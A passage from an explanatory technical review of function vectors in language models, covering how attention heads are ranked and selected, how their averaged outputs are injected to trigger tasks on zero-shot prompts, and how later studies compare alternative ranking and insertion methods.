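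Wang then applied a stricter test, using pairs of prompts with the same query but examples of different rules. Wang inserted a head's contribution from one prompt into the run on the other, along the direct path to the output layer, and expressed the effect as a fraction of the full difference between the two prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $R$ is 1.2 on the original prompt and −0.8 on the prompt with the other rule, a difference of 2.0. If inserting one head's contribution raises $R$ from −0.8 to −0.5, that head accounts for 0.3 of the 2.0, or 15%.

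Wang classed a head as a writer if its average effect was significant and at least 5%, and as a canceller if the effect was significant and −5% or lower. This produced 54 writer and 27 canceller assignments across the six settings. There are fewer different heads than assignments, because the same head can qualify in both rule families.

The cancellers clustered in early to middle layers, and 23 of the 27 had a writer in an earlier layer. This order is consistent with heads that weaken a prediction earlier layers have begun to form. Wang cites earlier work on copy suppression, in which heads lower the probability of words from the context that earlier components predict too strongly, improving the model's overall calibration. A head that lowers the correct answer on one task may therefore be useful across ordinary text.

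#### Removing the two groups

Wang then set the output of each group to zero on 500 new prompts per setting. Removing the cancellers raised $R$ by 0.13 to 0.29 in every setting, while removing the writers lowered it by 0.25 to 0.99. The largest increase multiplies the odds in favour of the correct label by about 1.3, and the largest decrease divides them by about 2.7.

In the smallest model on the hierarchical rules, the effects of the two groups almost exactly offset each other. Removing the writers lowered $R$ by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups caused no measurable change, so an experiment that only removed them together would have missed their effects.

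Accuracy, in per cent, changed as follows:

| Model and rule family | Intact | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, hierarchical | 54.6 | 49.4 | 61.4 | 57.6 |
| 1B, hierarchical | 57.6 | 41.6 | 60.0 | 45.6 |
| 1.4B, hierarchical | 60.8 | 53.6 | 65.4 | 60.4 |
| 410M, modular | 55.6 | 54.8 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| 1B, modular | 54.6 | 31.2 | 58.2 | 38.6 |
| 1.4B, modular | 56.2 | 55.6 | 59.8 | 50.4 |

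Zeroing the cancellers' outputs improved accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. When Wang replaced the outputs with task means instead, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 7.4.

These gains are hard to interpret because the intact models barely perform the tasks, choosing the correct one of two labels 54.6% to 60.8% of the time. Some prompts also do not determine the answer. The four examples quoted above also fit the rule "the second number exceeds 3", which would make the answer for 6,3 B.

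The labels may also be unevenly distributed. If all pairs of numbers and all four rules in a family are equally common, and A always marks the pairs that satisfy the rule, then B is the correct answer in about 61% of hierarchical prompts and 71% of modular ones. Under these assumptions, a model that always answered B would match or beat the intact models in every row of the table, so an ablation could raise accuracy just by making the model answer B more often.

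One of Wang's results fits this suspicion. Replacing the writers' outputs with their task means raised accuracy on the modular rules by 4.0 to 8.8 points, although these heads are supposed to support the correct answer. $R$ still fell on average in those runs. The two measures can diverge because accuracy depends only on whether $R$ is on the right side of zero for each prompt, while the average of $R$ also depends on how far it moves.

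The division into writers and cancellers is better supported than the gains in accuracy. The paired prompts share a query and differ only in the examples, so a head that always favours B makes the same contribution to both and shows no effect. A head is classed as a canceller only if changing the examples shifts its contribution in the wrong direction.

#### What the cancellers respond to

From the last token, the writer heads directed 34% to 52% of their attention to the labels in the examples, much like the heads in GPT-J. The canceller heads directed 9 to 17 percentage points less there, and more to the comma and space that format the prompt. However, when Wang split each head's contribution by source position, the examples and the query accounted for most of the effect in 20 of the 27 cases, which suggests that cancellers don't simply respond to the format. A position that receives little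 attention can still contribute a lot if the vector there points strongly towards one label.

Wang checked this by keeping the attention weights of the strongest canceller in each setting fixed and shuffling the vectors they were applied to. This removed 52% to 83% of the head's negative contribution. The suppression therefore depends on the content at each position, and attention plots alone would have been misleading.

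#### Roles that change with the task

When Wang applied the groups found with one rule family to the other, the groups kept their opposing effects in all three models. Wang also tested the smallest model on ordinary four-example prompts for antonyms and capital cities. Removing the cancellers found with the hierarchical rules lowered the logit of the correct antonym by 1.56, so this group supported the right answer on antonyms, but it still opposed the right answer on capital cities.

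In this model, the three cancellers found with the modular rules (11-4, 12-0 and 14-3) are also among the six found with the hierarchical rules. Removing only these three had almost no effect on antonyms, so the large effect of removing all six must involve the other three (10-8, 13-1 and 19-15), either alone or in combination with the first three. Head 11-4, the strongest canceller on both rule families, switched to supporting antonyms, but removing it alone lowered the logit by only 0.069.

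"Writer" and "canceller" describe what a head does on a particular task and may not apply on another. The size of a head's effect doesn't reliably indicate its role either. Wang ranked heads by the absolute effect of ablating them. For the hierarchical rules, the top 20 contained 9 of the 14 cancellers and only 1 of the 27 writers. For the modular rules, they contained 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers. The AIE avoids this confusion because it keeps the sign of each head's effect.

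#### Relevance to the heads selected by AIE

Despite the paper's title, Wang shortlisted heads by direct logit attribution rather than AIE, and acknowledges that the overlap between the heads chosen by the two methods is unknown. There is reason to expect limited overlap, because direct logit attribution favours heads that push towards an answer by themselves, while AIE also credits heads for supplying information that later layers turn into an answer. A head of the latter kind could have little direct effect on the labels and so be left off Wang's shortlist.

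The AIE ranking also depends on the sign of the effect. A head that makes the correct answer less likely on most tasks (a negative CIE) will rank at the bottom, so the ten heads selected in GPT-J are unlikely to include any that do this consistently.

A head that helps on most tasks but harms others could still be selected. Suppose a head had a CIE of 0.06 on 16 of the 18 tasks and −0.03 on the other two. Its AIE would be 0.05, close to the highest in GPT-J, and its task mean would go into the function vectors for all 18 tasks, including the two it harms. The plots by task suggest this is unlikely for most of the tasks that Todd and colleagues used to rank heads, since largely the same heads have strong positive effects throughout. The plots are weaker evidence about other tasks, for which the vectors use the same ten heads without any check that each one helps.

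## Building the vector and adding it to a prompt without examples

With the heads settled, computing a function vector takes one sum. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of function vector heads, the vector for task $t$ is

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j}\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

Todd and colleagues use the same heads for every task, so the function vectors for two tasks differ only because those heads produce different outputs on each task's prompts. To build a vector for a new task, they only need the heads' average outputs over a set of few-shot prompts for that task (100 for GPT-J). Each GPT-J function vector has 4,096 numbers, the same width as the model's residual stream.

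To apply it, they run the model on a new prompt, pause after layer $\ell$, and add the vector to the state at the last token:

$$h_\ell := h_\ell + v_t$$

The remaining layers then run as usual. The weights, the earlier layers and the states at all other tokens are unchanged. Todd and colleagues inject the vector about a third of the way through the network, at layer 9 in GPT-J, because that depth worked well in practice.

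The patching used to rank the heads replaces a head's output with its task mean. Injection keeps the outputs that the heads produce on the new prompt and adds the vector as well. Six of the ten heads selected in GPT-J are in layers after the ninth, so the injected vector also changes what those heads compute.

### Summing outputs from different layers

The sum includes the outputs of heads in layers 8, 15 and even 24. Adding across layers makes sense because the residual stream is itself a running sum. Each layer adds its output to the stream without a matrix transforming what is already there, so heads in different layers write into the same coordinates, and later components receive their total.

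A direction may not have the same meaning at every layer. In an ordinary few-shot run, head 15-5 adds its output at layer 15, and only later layers can use it. The function vector adds the same output at layer 9, six layers early, and adds head 24-6's output fifteen layers early. If layers 10 to 15 represent information differently from the layers that normally use these heads' outputs, the vector could disrupt their computation. Adding the outputs early seems to do little harm, because Todd and colleagues reached about the same accuracy on most tasks when they added each head's mean output at its own layer.

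### One query with and without the vector

GPT-J often responds to a zero-shot prompt by repeating the query. Todd and colleagues show what happens when they add the vector for "give the next item" or "give the previous item" at layer 9:

| Query | No vector | Next-item vector | Previous-item vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Sunday | Monday | Saturday |
| December | December | January | November |
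| z | z | a | y |
| seven | eight | eight | six |
| 21 | I don't know | 22 | 20 |

Each row uses the same prompt, so the differences within a row come only from the vector. The vector also works when a sequence wraps around, as from December to January.

Todd and colleagues measured how much the capital-city vector changes the log probability of individual tokens. With the query "South Africa", the log probability of "Pret", the first token of "Pretoria", rises the most, by 4.7, which makes the token about 110 times as likely as without the vector. The next four are "Johannes", "Dur", "Cape" and "Kimber", which begin the names of other South African cities and rise by 3.7 to 4.2. "London" rises by only 1.3, which makes it less than four times as likely.

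With the query "Syria", the same vector raises "Damascus" the most, by 4.9, and "Raqqa" and "Aleppo" are also among the top five. The vector is an average over prompts about many countries, so it can contain little information about South Africa or Syria in particular. The city names must come from the model's processing of the query.

The vector's effect is less precise than the name "country-capital" suggests. Among the runners-up, Johannesburg and Aleppo gain nearly as much as the capitals, though neither is a capital. Part of the effect may be to make the model favor cities in the country, with a further preference for the capital.

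### Accuracy on six tasks

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors mainly on six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals. These are the average accuracies for GPT-J, in per cent:

| | Shuffled-label prompts | Zero-shot prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 39.1 | 5.5 |
| Layer average | 79.5 | 9.5 |
| Function vector | 90.8 | 57.5 |

The function vector scores 11 points higher than the layer average on shuffled-label prompts and 48 points higher on zero-shot prompts. A whole hidden state evidently contains much that interferes when the prompt contains no other guidance, and selecting ten heads removes most of it.

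The 33-point gap between the two kinds of prompt makes sense, because only the shuffled-label prompts show the layout and the kind of answer, and the ranking did not measure whether heads convey this information. Part of the strong result on shuffled-label prompts is also expected, because Todd and colleagues chose the heads for their ability to restore answers on such prompts. The zero-shot result is the more demanding test, although they considered zero-shot accuracy when deciding how many heads to use.

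#### How they score an answer

An answer counts as correct if the most probable next token is the first token of the expected answer. For "South Africa", "Pret" is enough to count as "Pretoria". The rule makes no difference for antonyms, since Todd and colleagues kept only pairs of single-token words. It is more lenient for longer answers, because several words can share a first token.

The scoring is also strict, because only one answer counts. For the English word "advertisement", the dataset expects "publicité". The French vector raises the log probability of "ann", which begins the equally good "annonce", by 7.6, a roughly 2,000-fold increase in probability, but "annonce" would count as an error. For "wolf", GPT-J gives a wrong answer even with the vector, although the log probability of "lou", the start of "loup", rises by 6.3. Accuracy can therefore miss a large effect when the expected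 answer doesn't become the most likely one or when the vector favours a different valid answer.

The test includes only queries that GPT-J answers correctly with ten examples, so an accuracy of 57.5% is best read as the share of the model's few-shot performance that the vector recovers. When Todd and colleagues included all queries, accuracy was very similar, with slight drops on a few tasks.

#### Differences between tasks

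The average conceals a wide spread. Zero-shot accuracy with the vector was:

| Task | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Capital cities | 83.2 |
| Capitalising | 70.5 |
| Antonyms | 48.2 |
| Plurals | 47.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 |
| Past tenses | 19.7 |

These six figures average 52.2% rather than 57.5%, so they must come from a different set of runs, but the gap is small compared with the differences between tasks.

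The template and the point of injection seem to be partly responsible for the poor result for past tenses. Adding each head's output at its own layer works better for this task, and in four out of five prompts written as ordinary sentences, the same vector produced the past tense about half the time or more. The poor result therefore does not mean that the vector fails to encode the task.

On 34 further tasks the vectors reached 46.1% on zero-shot prompts and 80.4% on shuffled-label prompts. These tasks appear to be the other 12 used to rank the heads and the 22 mostly extractive ones that were not. An extractive task, such as choosing the one fruit among several animals, requires the model to find a word in the prompt rather than recall or transform one. Vectors from the same ten heads help with both kinds of task, which suggests that these heads encode which task the examples show, regardless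 of how the model then performs it.

### Tasks where the vector does little

Todd and colleagues name four tasks on which adding the vector to GPT-J has little effect at any layer: giving synonyms, classifying sentiment, naming an athlete's sport, and "lowercase first letter", which involves changing capitals to small letters. GPT-J can do all four when given ten examples, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the failures.

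The scoring may partly explain the low result for synonyms, because most words have several synonyms and only the one in the dataset counts as correct. The examples in a few-shot prompt may steer the model towards the kind of synonym the dataset uses, and averaging over many prompts may lose that effect. The low result for naming an athlete's sport is harder to explain, because the task requires recalling a fact about a name, and so does naming a capital, which had the best result. The low result for lowercasing is just as hard to explain, given the 70.5% for capitalising.

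Sentiment classification shows that the problem can lie in how the vector is built. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025), Yang, Cho and colleagues trained a vector instead of averaging head outputs. They added it to the last token's state on zero-shot prompts and adjusted its numbers by gradient descent until the model gave the correct answers, leaving the model's weights unchanged. On SST-2, the set of film reviews labelled positive or negative that the sentiment task comes from, one such vector at the first layer of Llama 3.1 (8B) reached 92.9% accuracy.

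A single added vector can therefore be enough for sentiment, at least in that model. The comparison is not quite fair, because training uses the correct answers to search for the best vector, whereas a function vector is built only from what some heads already do. But it shows that when a task's function vector is weak, another vector may still trigger the task.

### Adding the vector late

Todd and colleagues repeated the zero-shot test at every layer. On the abstractive tasks, accuracy is highest when they add the vector at early or middle layers. Accuracy drops sharply about two thirds of the way through the model and is close to zero in the last layers. The larger models they tested show the same pattern. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* found that in a model that also processes images, the effects peak in the middle layers and are weak in later ones.

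Todd and colleagues infer from this drop that the vector does not perform the task itself. On their project page, they describe it as triggering a procedure that the model then executes. If later layers execute that procedure, a vector added after those layers is too late to trigger it.

The secure part of this inference is that the vector must work mainly through the layers that follow it, because accuracy varies so much with the injection layer. If no later layer responded to the vector, the residual stream would carry it unchanged to the final state, which would be $h_L + v_t$ wherever the vector was added. Accuracy would then be the same for every injection layer.

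Antonyms also show that something after the injection must combine the vector with the query. Todd and colleagues point out that if adding a fixed vector to "big" gave "small", and adding it to "small" gave "big", then adding it twice would return to the starting point, so the vector would have to be zero. This argument assumes that the additions land exactly on the two words, but a weaker assumption is enough. Suppose that GPT-J would repeat either word without the vector. A vector added to the final state shifts the score of "small" relative to "big" by the same amount for both queries. A shift large enough to change the answer for "big" to "small" would also make the model more likely to repeat "small" when the query is "small", so no fixed shift can correct both answers.

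The figures for capital cities show this. If the vector shifted every token's score by a fixed amount, "Pret" would gain about as much relative to "London" after "Syria" as after "South Africa". After "South Africa", "Pret" gains 3.4 more than "London". After "Syria", "London" rises by 2.2. "Pret" is not among the five tokens that rise the most, and the fifth rises by 3.8, so "Pret" gains at most 1.6 more than "London".

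To find which components respond to a trained vector, Yang and colleagues injected one halfway through Llama 3.1 (8B) and scored every later attention head by how strongly its output influenced the correct answer. Setting the top 10% of these heads to zero lowered accuracy far more than removing a random 10%. The important heads were concentrated just after the injection layer and near the end of the network.

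In a second experiment, they applied the later heads' value and output matrices to the vector, added up the results, rescaled the sum to the original vector's length and injected it in place of that vector. This restored much of the gain in accuracy, while a similar reconstruction from the feed-forward networks restored much less. Although the experiments used trained vectors, they show that the "procedure" runs largely through attention heads in later layers.

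### Too late or too small?

None of this explains why the effect disappears at two thirds of the depth. The layers that carry out the task may already have run by then. Alternatively, late layers might still be able to use the function vector, but it may be too small relative to the residual stream, which grows as each layer adds to it while the vector stays the same size.

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) measured the length of the hidden states at each layer of seven models, using a million tokens of Wikipedia. The length increased with depth, and GPT-J was among the most extreme cases.

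Length matters because a layer does not read the residual stream directly. As Gupta and colleagues explain, layer normalisation first rescales the state to a fixed length, the square root of its number of dimensions, which is 64 in GPT-J. Suppose that the state has length 100 and the function vector has length 30 and points at right angles to it. After rescaling, the vector's part of the state has length

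$$64 \times \frac{30}{\sqrt{100^2 + 30^2}} \approx 18$$

If the state has grown to 300 by a late layer, the same vector contributes only about 6, a third of its earlier strength.

The sudden drop in accuracy doesn't show whether growth of the residual stream is the cause. Such growth is gradual, so it doesn't easily explain a sudden drop. The forum post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the stream's norm increases by about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, which would dilute the vector by a factor of about 1.6 over ten layers. But accuracy could still fall steeply, because an answer counts only if the model ranks it first, and a slightly weaker effect from the vector may leave many answers in second place.

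#### Experiments that vary the scale

The obvious test is to multiply the vector. If size is the problem, a large enough multiple should work in late layers too.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* injects $\alpha v$ instead of $v$ and searches for the best multiplier $\alpha$, up to 25 or 30 in Gemma 2 models and up to 24 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These wide ranges suggest that a function vector's original size is not always best, which could also explain why some of the vectors in GPT-J seem weak. The search keeps only the best combination of layer and multiplier, and it stops at a fixed layer in each model, between about a third and two thirds of the way through, so it does not test whether a larger vector would work near the end of the model.

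In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) searched the whole network on 12 tasks and six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, using multipliers from 0.5 to 5. Nadaf built each vector by subtracting the average hidden state on zero-shot prompts from the average on few-shot prompts, rather than by summing head outputs, and added it back at the layer it came from. A vector from a late layer therefore came from a residual stream whose norm had already grown, and the multiplier could enlarge it up to five times.

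Early layers still worked best. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 base model, the best layer, averaged across prompt templates, was 6.5 for capital cities and 11 for antonyms. If size were the whole explanation, late layers should have worked about as well.

The experiment is limited evidence about function vectors for two reasons. A difference of late hidden states may contain traces of typical answers instead of the task, so its failure doesn't imply that a sum of mid-layer head outputs would also fail. Nadaf's zero-shot prompts also include a description of the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vector has less information to add than it would after a bare "Q:" and "A:".

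Yang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that vectors added in late layers can still affect the model's output. They trained a vector for each layer, with no constraint on its length or direction. Across seven datasets in Llama 3.1 (8B), the trained vectors became less accurate with depth but still had a clear effect in late layers, where function vectors and whole-state task vectors failed. They conclude that there is no depth beyond which a model cannot use an injected vector.

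The vector's direction changes as well as its size, so this does not show that size was the obstacle. When Yang and colleagues decoded their vectors into words, the early ones gave unrelated tokens and the late ones gave words related to the task. A late trained vector seems to push the model directly towards the possible answers rather than specify the task for later layers to carry out.

The choice of datasets also favours late vectors, because four of the seven are classification tasks with only a few labels. If the model already represents a review as favourable but would otherwise continue with some other word, a fixed vector that makes both "positive" and "negative" more likely can be enough to produce the right label. A fixed vector cannot do the same for naming capitals, because each country needs a different answer.

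GPT-J's results on extractive tasks give a further hint about why adding the vector at a late layer can lower accuracy. Todd and colleagues describe accuracy on these tasks as fairly flat across layers, with many tasks peaking in the middle. Dilution should weaken a late vector on any task. If accuracy drops because too few layers remain to carry out the task, the drop can come later for tasks that the model completes later, and fetching a word from the prompt may be one of them. In the larger models, though, late injection did lower accuracy on extractive tasks.

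Having too few layers left is the better explanation for tasks such as antonyms and capitals, but dilution may well contribute. Enlarging GPT-J's function vectors at each layer, so that their size relative to the residual stream stays the same as at layer 9, could separate the two explanations, but none of these experiments does this.

#### Whether the later computation is non-linear

The drop alone does not establish Todd and colleagues' further claim that the vector triggers *non-linear* computation in later layers. Even if each later layer only multiplied the vector by a matrix, late injection would fail whenever the skipped layers were needed to rotate the vector into the right direction.

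Yang and colleagues fitted a single matrix that predicts how an injected vector changes the final state, then used it to construct a substitute vector. At most layers the substitute worked as well as the original. The matrix mainly rotates vectors from early layers towards the words used as labels, and mainly stretches vectors from late layers, which already point in roughly that direction.

This analysis used SST-2, where the same change to the final state can work for every review. In the antonym task, a fixed shift cannot correct both "big" and "small". The linear account may be right for choosing between two labels, but for antonyms and capital cities the vector's effect has to depend on the query.

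## Other ways to rank the heads and insert their outputs

Todd and colleagues rank heads by AIE, add up the mean task outputs of the top-ranked ones and inject the sum at a single layer. Other researchers have since changed how the heads are ranked, how their outputs are inserted, or both. Their experiments show which parts of the method affect accuracy. They also show, puzzlingly, that rankings that agree on only some of the heads can produce vectors that work about equally well.

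### Relevance propagation

Pham and colleagues replaced AIE with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's score for an answer among the internal values that produced it. The procedure starts from the answer's logit and works back towards the input. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, describe its central rule: in every layer, the shares must add up to the logit. Where a value is a weighted sum of inputs $x_i$, each input receives a part of the value's relevance $R$ in proportion to what it contributed:

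$$R_i = \frac{w_i x_i}{\sum_k w_k x_k}\,R$$

Suppose the logit of "bad" is 6, to which one head contributes 5, another −1 and everything else 2. These contributions are the relevances. The method then divides the first head's 5 among the positions it attended to, and so on down to the input. A component has positive relevance if it raised the logit and negative relevance if it lowered it.

In a purely linear network, multiplying each value by its gradient, the rate at which the logit changes with that value, would give the same shares. This goes wrong at some steps in a transformer. Layer normalisation gives the same output if its whole input doubles, so the shares computed from plain gradients cancel to zero. An attention head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and plain gradients assign the full product to each factor, which counts it twice. AttnLRP, the version Pham and colleagues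 use, treats the divisor in the normalisation as a constant and assigns half the product to each factor.

These corrections change only how the gradients are computed. One ordinary run and one backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients during training, therefore give the relevance of every head at once, whereas AIE needs a separate patched run for each head. Pham and colleagues timed both rankings on the same graphics card:

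| Model | AIE, prompts per minute | Relevance, prompts per minute | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 4.57 | 1,542 | 337 times |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 2.96 | 1,168 | 394 times |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.63 | 1,308 | 803 times |

The average speed-up is 511 times. On the largest of the three models, 450 prompts would take about 20 seconds instead of hours.

All three models are instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers trained them further to follow requests, and the vectors come from written instructions instead of examples. One antonym prompt begins "Provide a word that is the semantic opposite" and continues with the query. To score the heads, Pham and colleagues first mark the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". They do this by hand, deleting words until any further deletion would leave the task undefined. A head's score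 is the positive relevance of its attention from the last token $S$ to the set $J$ of marked words:

$$\rho^h = \sum_{j\in J} \max\big(R(A^h_{S,j}\mid y),\,0\big)$$

Here $A^h_{S,j}$ is the attention weight from the last token to word $j$, and $y$ is the correct answer. A head scores high if its attention to the task words raises the answer's logit.

### Accuracy with the new ranking

Pham and colleagues built vectors from the top 20 heads under each ranking and tested them on prompts with only a query, using more than 40 tasks, mostly from Todd and colleagues. They tried two ways of inserting the outputs in each of the three models, which gave six comparisons between the rankings. The vectors from the relevance ranking did better in all six, by up to 19.4 percentage points.

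Part of the improvement over AIE may come from the hand-marked task words, which the relevance score uses and AIE does not. Summing relevance over the whole prompt instead would show how much the marking contributes.

The advantage also depends on using one set of heads for every task, since patching does about as well when heads are chosen separately for each task. AIE may miss useful heads because it averages changes in probability across tasks, and a few tasks can dominate that average. Relevance divides up a logit and may be more comparable between tasks.

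The accuracy figures for antonyms seem to overstate the remaining failures. With relevance-ranked heads and separate insertion, one model gave 41 wrong answers. Seventeen were synonyms of the expected word, such as "bad" for "evil" and "disorder" for "chaos". Nine could be the beginning of a valid antonym, such as "imp" after "polite", presumably for "impolite". The other 15 were real failures, such as "enormous" as the opposite of "huge". Counting only these as errors gives an accuracy of 96%.

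A translation example is less convincing, because the new method made the model switch to Spanish but not translate its input. Pham and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model the sentence "I love Yellowstone National Park" and injected the English-Spanish outputs. The standard function vector produced a reply in English. The new method produced "Me too!" and then questions in Spanish about Yellowstone and national parks.

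Results from instructions may not carry over to few-shot prompts. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) found that instructions and examples rely on different but partly overlapping heads. Vectors from the two sources also had complementary benefits when injected together. Pham and colleagues used the instruction prompts from this paper.

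### One set of heads or one for each task

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, take task-specific selection much further. They compute a task mean $t$ for every head in the model, then blend it with the output $o$ that the head produces on a zero-shot prompt:

$$o := (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\,t$$

Each head has its own $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At 0 the head's output is unchanged, and at 1 the head's task mean replaces it. For each task, Park and colleagues fit the $\alpha$ values with 400 steps of gradient descent on zero-shot prompts with known answers. The model and the task means stay fixed, so training adjusts only 1,024 numbers in Llama 3.1 (8B), one per head.

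On 57 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, this method reached 90.0% accuracy, against 33.2% for the standard function vector and 76.8% for ordinary ten-shot prompts. Taking the head outputs from a single few-shot prompt instead of averaging over 50 lowered accuracy only to 89.7%, so averaging evidently matters little once training has set how much each head contributes.

Much of the gap between 33.2% and 90.0% may come from the training, as with the trained vectors of Yang and colleagues. The new method also beats the few-shot prompts that supplied its task means, so it must do more than restore the state that examples produce. The heads with a high $\alpha$ therefore need not be the ones the model relies on when it reads examples.

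Park and colleagues found that similar tasks tend to share important heads, while dissimilar tasks do not. This seems to conflict with the AIE rankings, in which mostly the same heads rank highest for every task. The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference, since about half of the 57 tasks are extractive, and the original AIE ranking leaves out extractive tasks. Training can also use a head that happens to help with one task, even if patching that head alone would have little effect.

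### Departure from a corpus baseline

The ranking proposed by Adler and colleagues needs neither correct answers nor corrupted prompts. They ask how far a head's output on few-shot prompts departs from what the head does in ordinary text. Their prompts end in a colon, so they estimate what each head adds at a colon on average. The estimate, which they call a mean field, combines the head's average attention to each vocabulary token with the average content it takes from that token. Subtracting this baseline $\hat z_{\ell j}$ from the task mean gives a deviation vector:

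$$r_{\ell j} = \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} - \hat z_{\ell j}$$

Adler and colleagues rank heads by the length of $r_{\ell j}$, the deviation of a head's task mean from its baseline. In two dimensions, a head with a task mean of (0, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0) has a deviation of length 3. It ranks above a head with a task mean of (10, 1) and a baseline of (10, 0), which has a larger output but a deviation of length 1. Once the baseline is available, the ranking takes one ordinary run per prompt.

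They compared this ranking with AIE on six tasks in Gemma 2 (2B), which has 208 heads, taking the top ten from each. The two sets shared only two or three heads. The table gives the percentage of 120 zero-shot queries answered correctly when they injected the deviation vectors, either summed at one layer or separately at each head's own layer:

| Task | AIE heads, summed | AIE heads, separate | Mean-field heads, summed | Mean-field heads, separate |
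|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 82 | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Capital cities | 91 | 88 | 1 | 19 |
| Past tenses | 87 | 89 | 93 | 97 |
| Country to language | 40 | 32 | 37 | 60 |
| Country to currency | 38 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| English to French | 10 | 24 | 26 | 71 |

Neither ranking is better overall. When the heads' outputs are inserted separately, the AIE heads do much better on capitals and currencies, while the mean-field heads do much better on languages and French.

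The results do not fit Adler and colleagues' suggestion that AIE is less reliable when the model can guess the answer from a corrupted prompt. The correct currency had an average probability of 0.28 on corrupted prompts, among the highest, yet the AIE heads did much better on that task. They did worse on French, where the average was only 0.04. A very low starting probability may be a bigger problem, because it keeps every head's CIE small. Adler and colleagues also used only ten corrupted prompts per task, so chance could have affected the rankings.

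To check whether subtracting the baseline matters, Adler and colleagues ranked heads by the length of the task mean alone. This ranking chose five or six of the same ten heads, but on capital cities the resulting vectors scored 0% however much they were enlarged. They conclude that ranking by raw size picks up heads whose outputs are large for reasons unrelated to the task. That is plausible, but capital cities are a poor test of the subtraction, because even the mean-field heads reached only 1% on this task with a summed vector and about 20% with separate insertion.

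The subtraction helps more clearly when building the vector. With the AIE heads and a summed vector, replacing task means with deviations raised accuracy from 57% to 82% on antonyms and from 47% to 87% on past tenses. In Gemma, the output that the heads add at any colon, regardless of the task, seems to interfere. For heads chosen by the mean-field ranking, the subtraction slightly lowered the average accuracy of summed vectors. The best result on a task often came from AIE heads with deviation vectors, or from mean-field heads with plain task means.

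In GPT-J, the choice of ranking made almost no difference to accuracy. The mean-field ranking included seven of Todd and colleagues' ten heads for antonyms, five for capital cities and four for past tenses. Accuracy with the two sets of task means was 84% and 86% on antonyms, 76% for both on capitals, and 97% and 100% on past tenses. With ten randomly chosen heads it was 0% to 1%, so accuracy does depend on choosing suitable heads.

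For past tenses, the same ten published heads gave only 19.7% in the original study. Adler and colleagues used a simpler prompt layout and doubled the size of the vectors. The difference is further evidence that the earlier failure came from how Todd and colleagues applied the vector.

### Inserting each output at its own layer

Pham and colleagues use the term "distributed function vector" for a set of task means that are inserted separately. It was more accurate than the sum in all three models and with both rankings, by up to 15.6 points. If anything, the comparison favored the sum, because they searched for the best layer at which to inject it, while the distributed version has no injection layer to choose.

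Adler and colleagues found a gain of similar size in Gemma. Over 72 matched comparisons, separate insertion averaged 57.0% and the summed vector 44.2%. With the AIE heads, however, separate insertion lowered accuracy on the language task from 40% to 32%.

In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues gained little from the same change. It helped on past tenses but lowered zero-shot accuracy on French. On shuffled-label prompts, it matched the single vector on all six main tasks.

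Most of GPT-J's selected heads lie close to the injection layer, which may be why summing hurts it less, but the Gemma results count against distance as the main explanation. In Gemma, the AIE heads are in layers 12 to 15 and the mean-field heads are mostly in layers 6 to 9. Adler and colleagues note that the AIE heads lie much further from the injection layer, yet summing lowered the two sets' scores by almost the same amount, 12.5 and 13.0 points. Differences between the models, or in how strongly the researchers scaled the vectors, could matter more.

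*Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes something between the two designs, with a separate vector for each layer:

$$v_\ell^{\,t} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \omega_{\ell j}\,\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

Each vector combines only the heads of its own layer, which avoids assuming that all layers share a vector space. Training sets the weight $\omega_{\ell j}$ of every head, which avoids a sharp cut-off after the top ten heads.

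However, distributing the outputs ties each one to its own layer, which rules out the experiment that revealed the late drop in accuracy. In that experiment, Todd and colleagues inserted a single vector at different layers. The distributed version is better for getting a model to perform a task, but the sum is a stricter test of whether one vector can specify the task.

### Why different heads can work

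Redundancy among heads would explain the GPT-J results well. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat et al., 2025) notes that several heads may perform the same function. If 20 heads in GPT-J performed the antonym task, two rankings could select different sets of ten and both succeed. Alternatively, the heads that the two sets share might produce most of the effect. Injecting only the shared heads' outputs, and then only the other heads' outputs, would distinguish these possibilities.

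Simple duplication does not explain the Gemma results, because interchangeable sets of heads should succeed on the same tasks. With separate insertion, the AIE heads score 76% on currencies and the mean-field heads score 0%. The different depths of the two sets suggest that some of the heads may work in sequence. Heads in layers 6 to 9 could write information that heads in layers 12 to 15 read, in which case injecting at either stage could trigger the task. One could test this by injecting the early heads' outputs while holding the later heads at their zero-shot values. If the effect disappeared, the early heads would be working through the later ones.

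The rankings also measure different things. Unlike AIE, the mean-field score is high for heads with unusual output whether or not that output helps with the task, which may be why the mean-field heads sometimes fail completely. Relevance is high for heads that connect the task words to the answer while all the other heads are working normally. Pham and colleagues found that AIE and relevance choose mostly different heads even from the same instructions, and that the heads they share are all in the middle layers. *Causality ≠ Invariance* ranks heads by how similar their outputs are across prompt formats, and the resulting set barely overlaps with the AIE heads.

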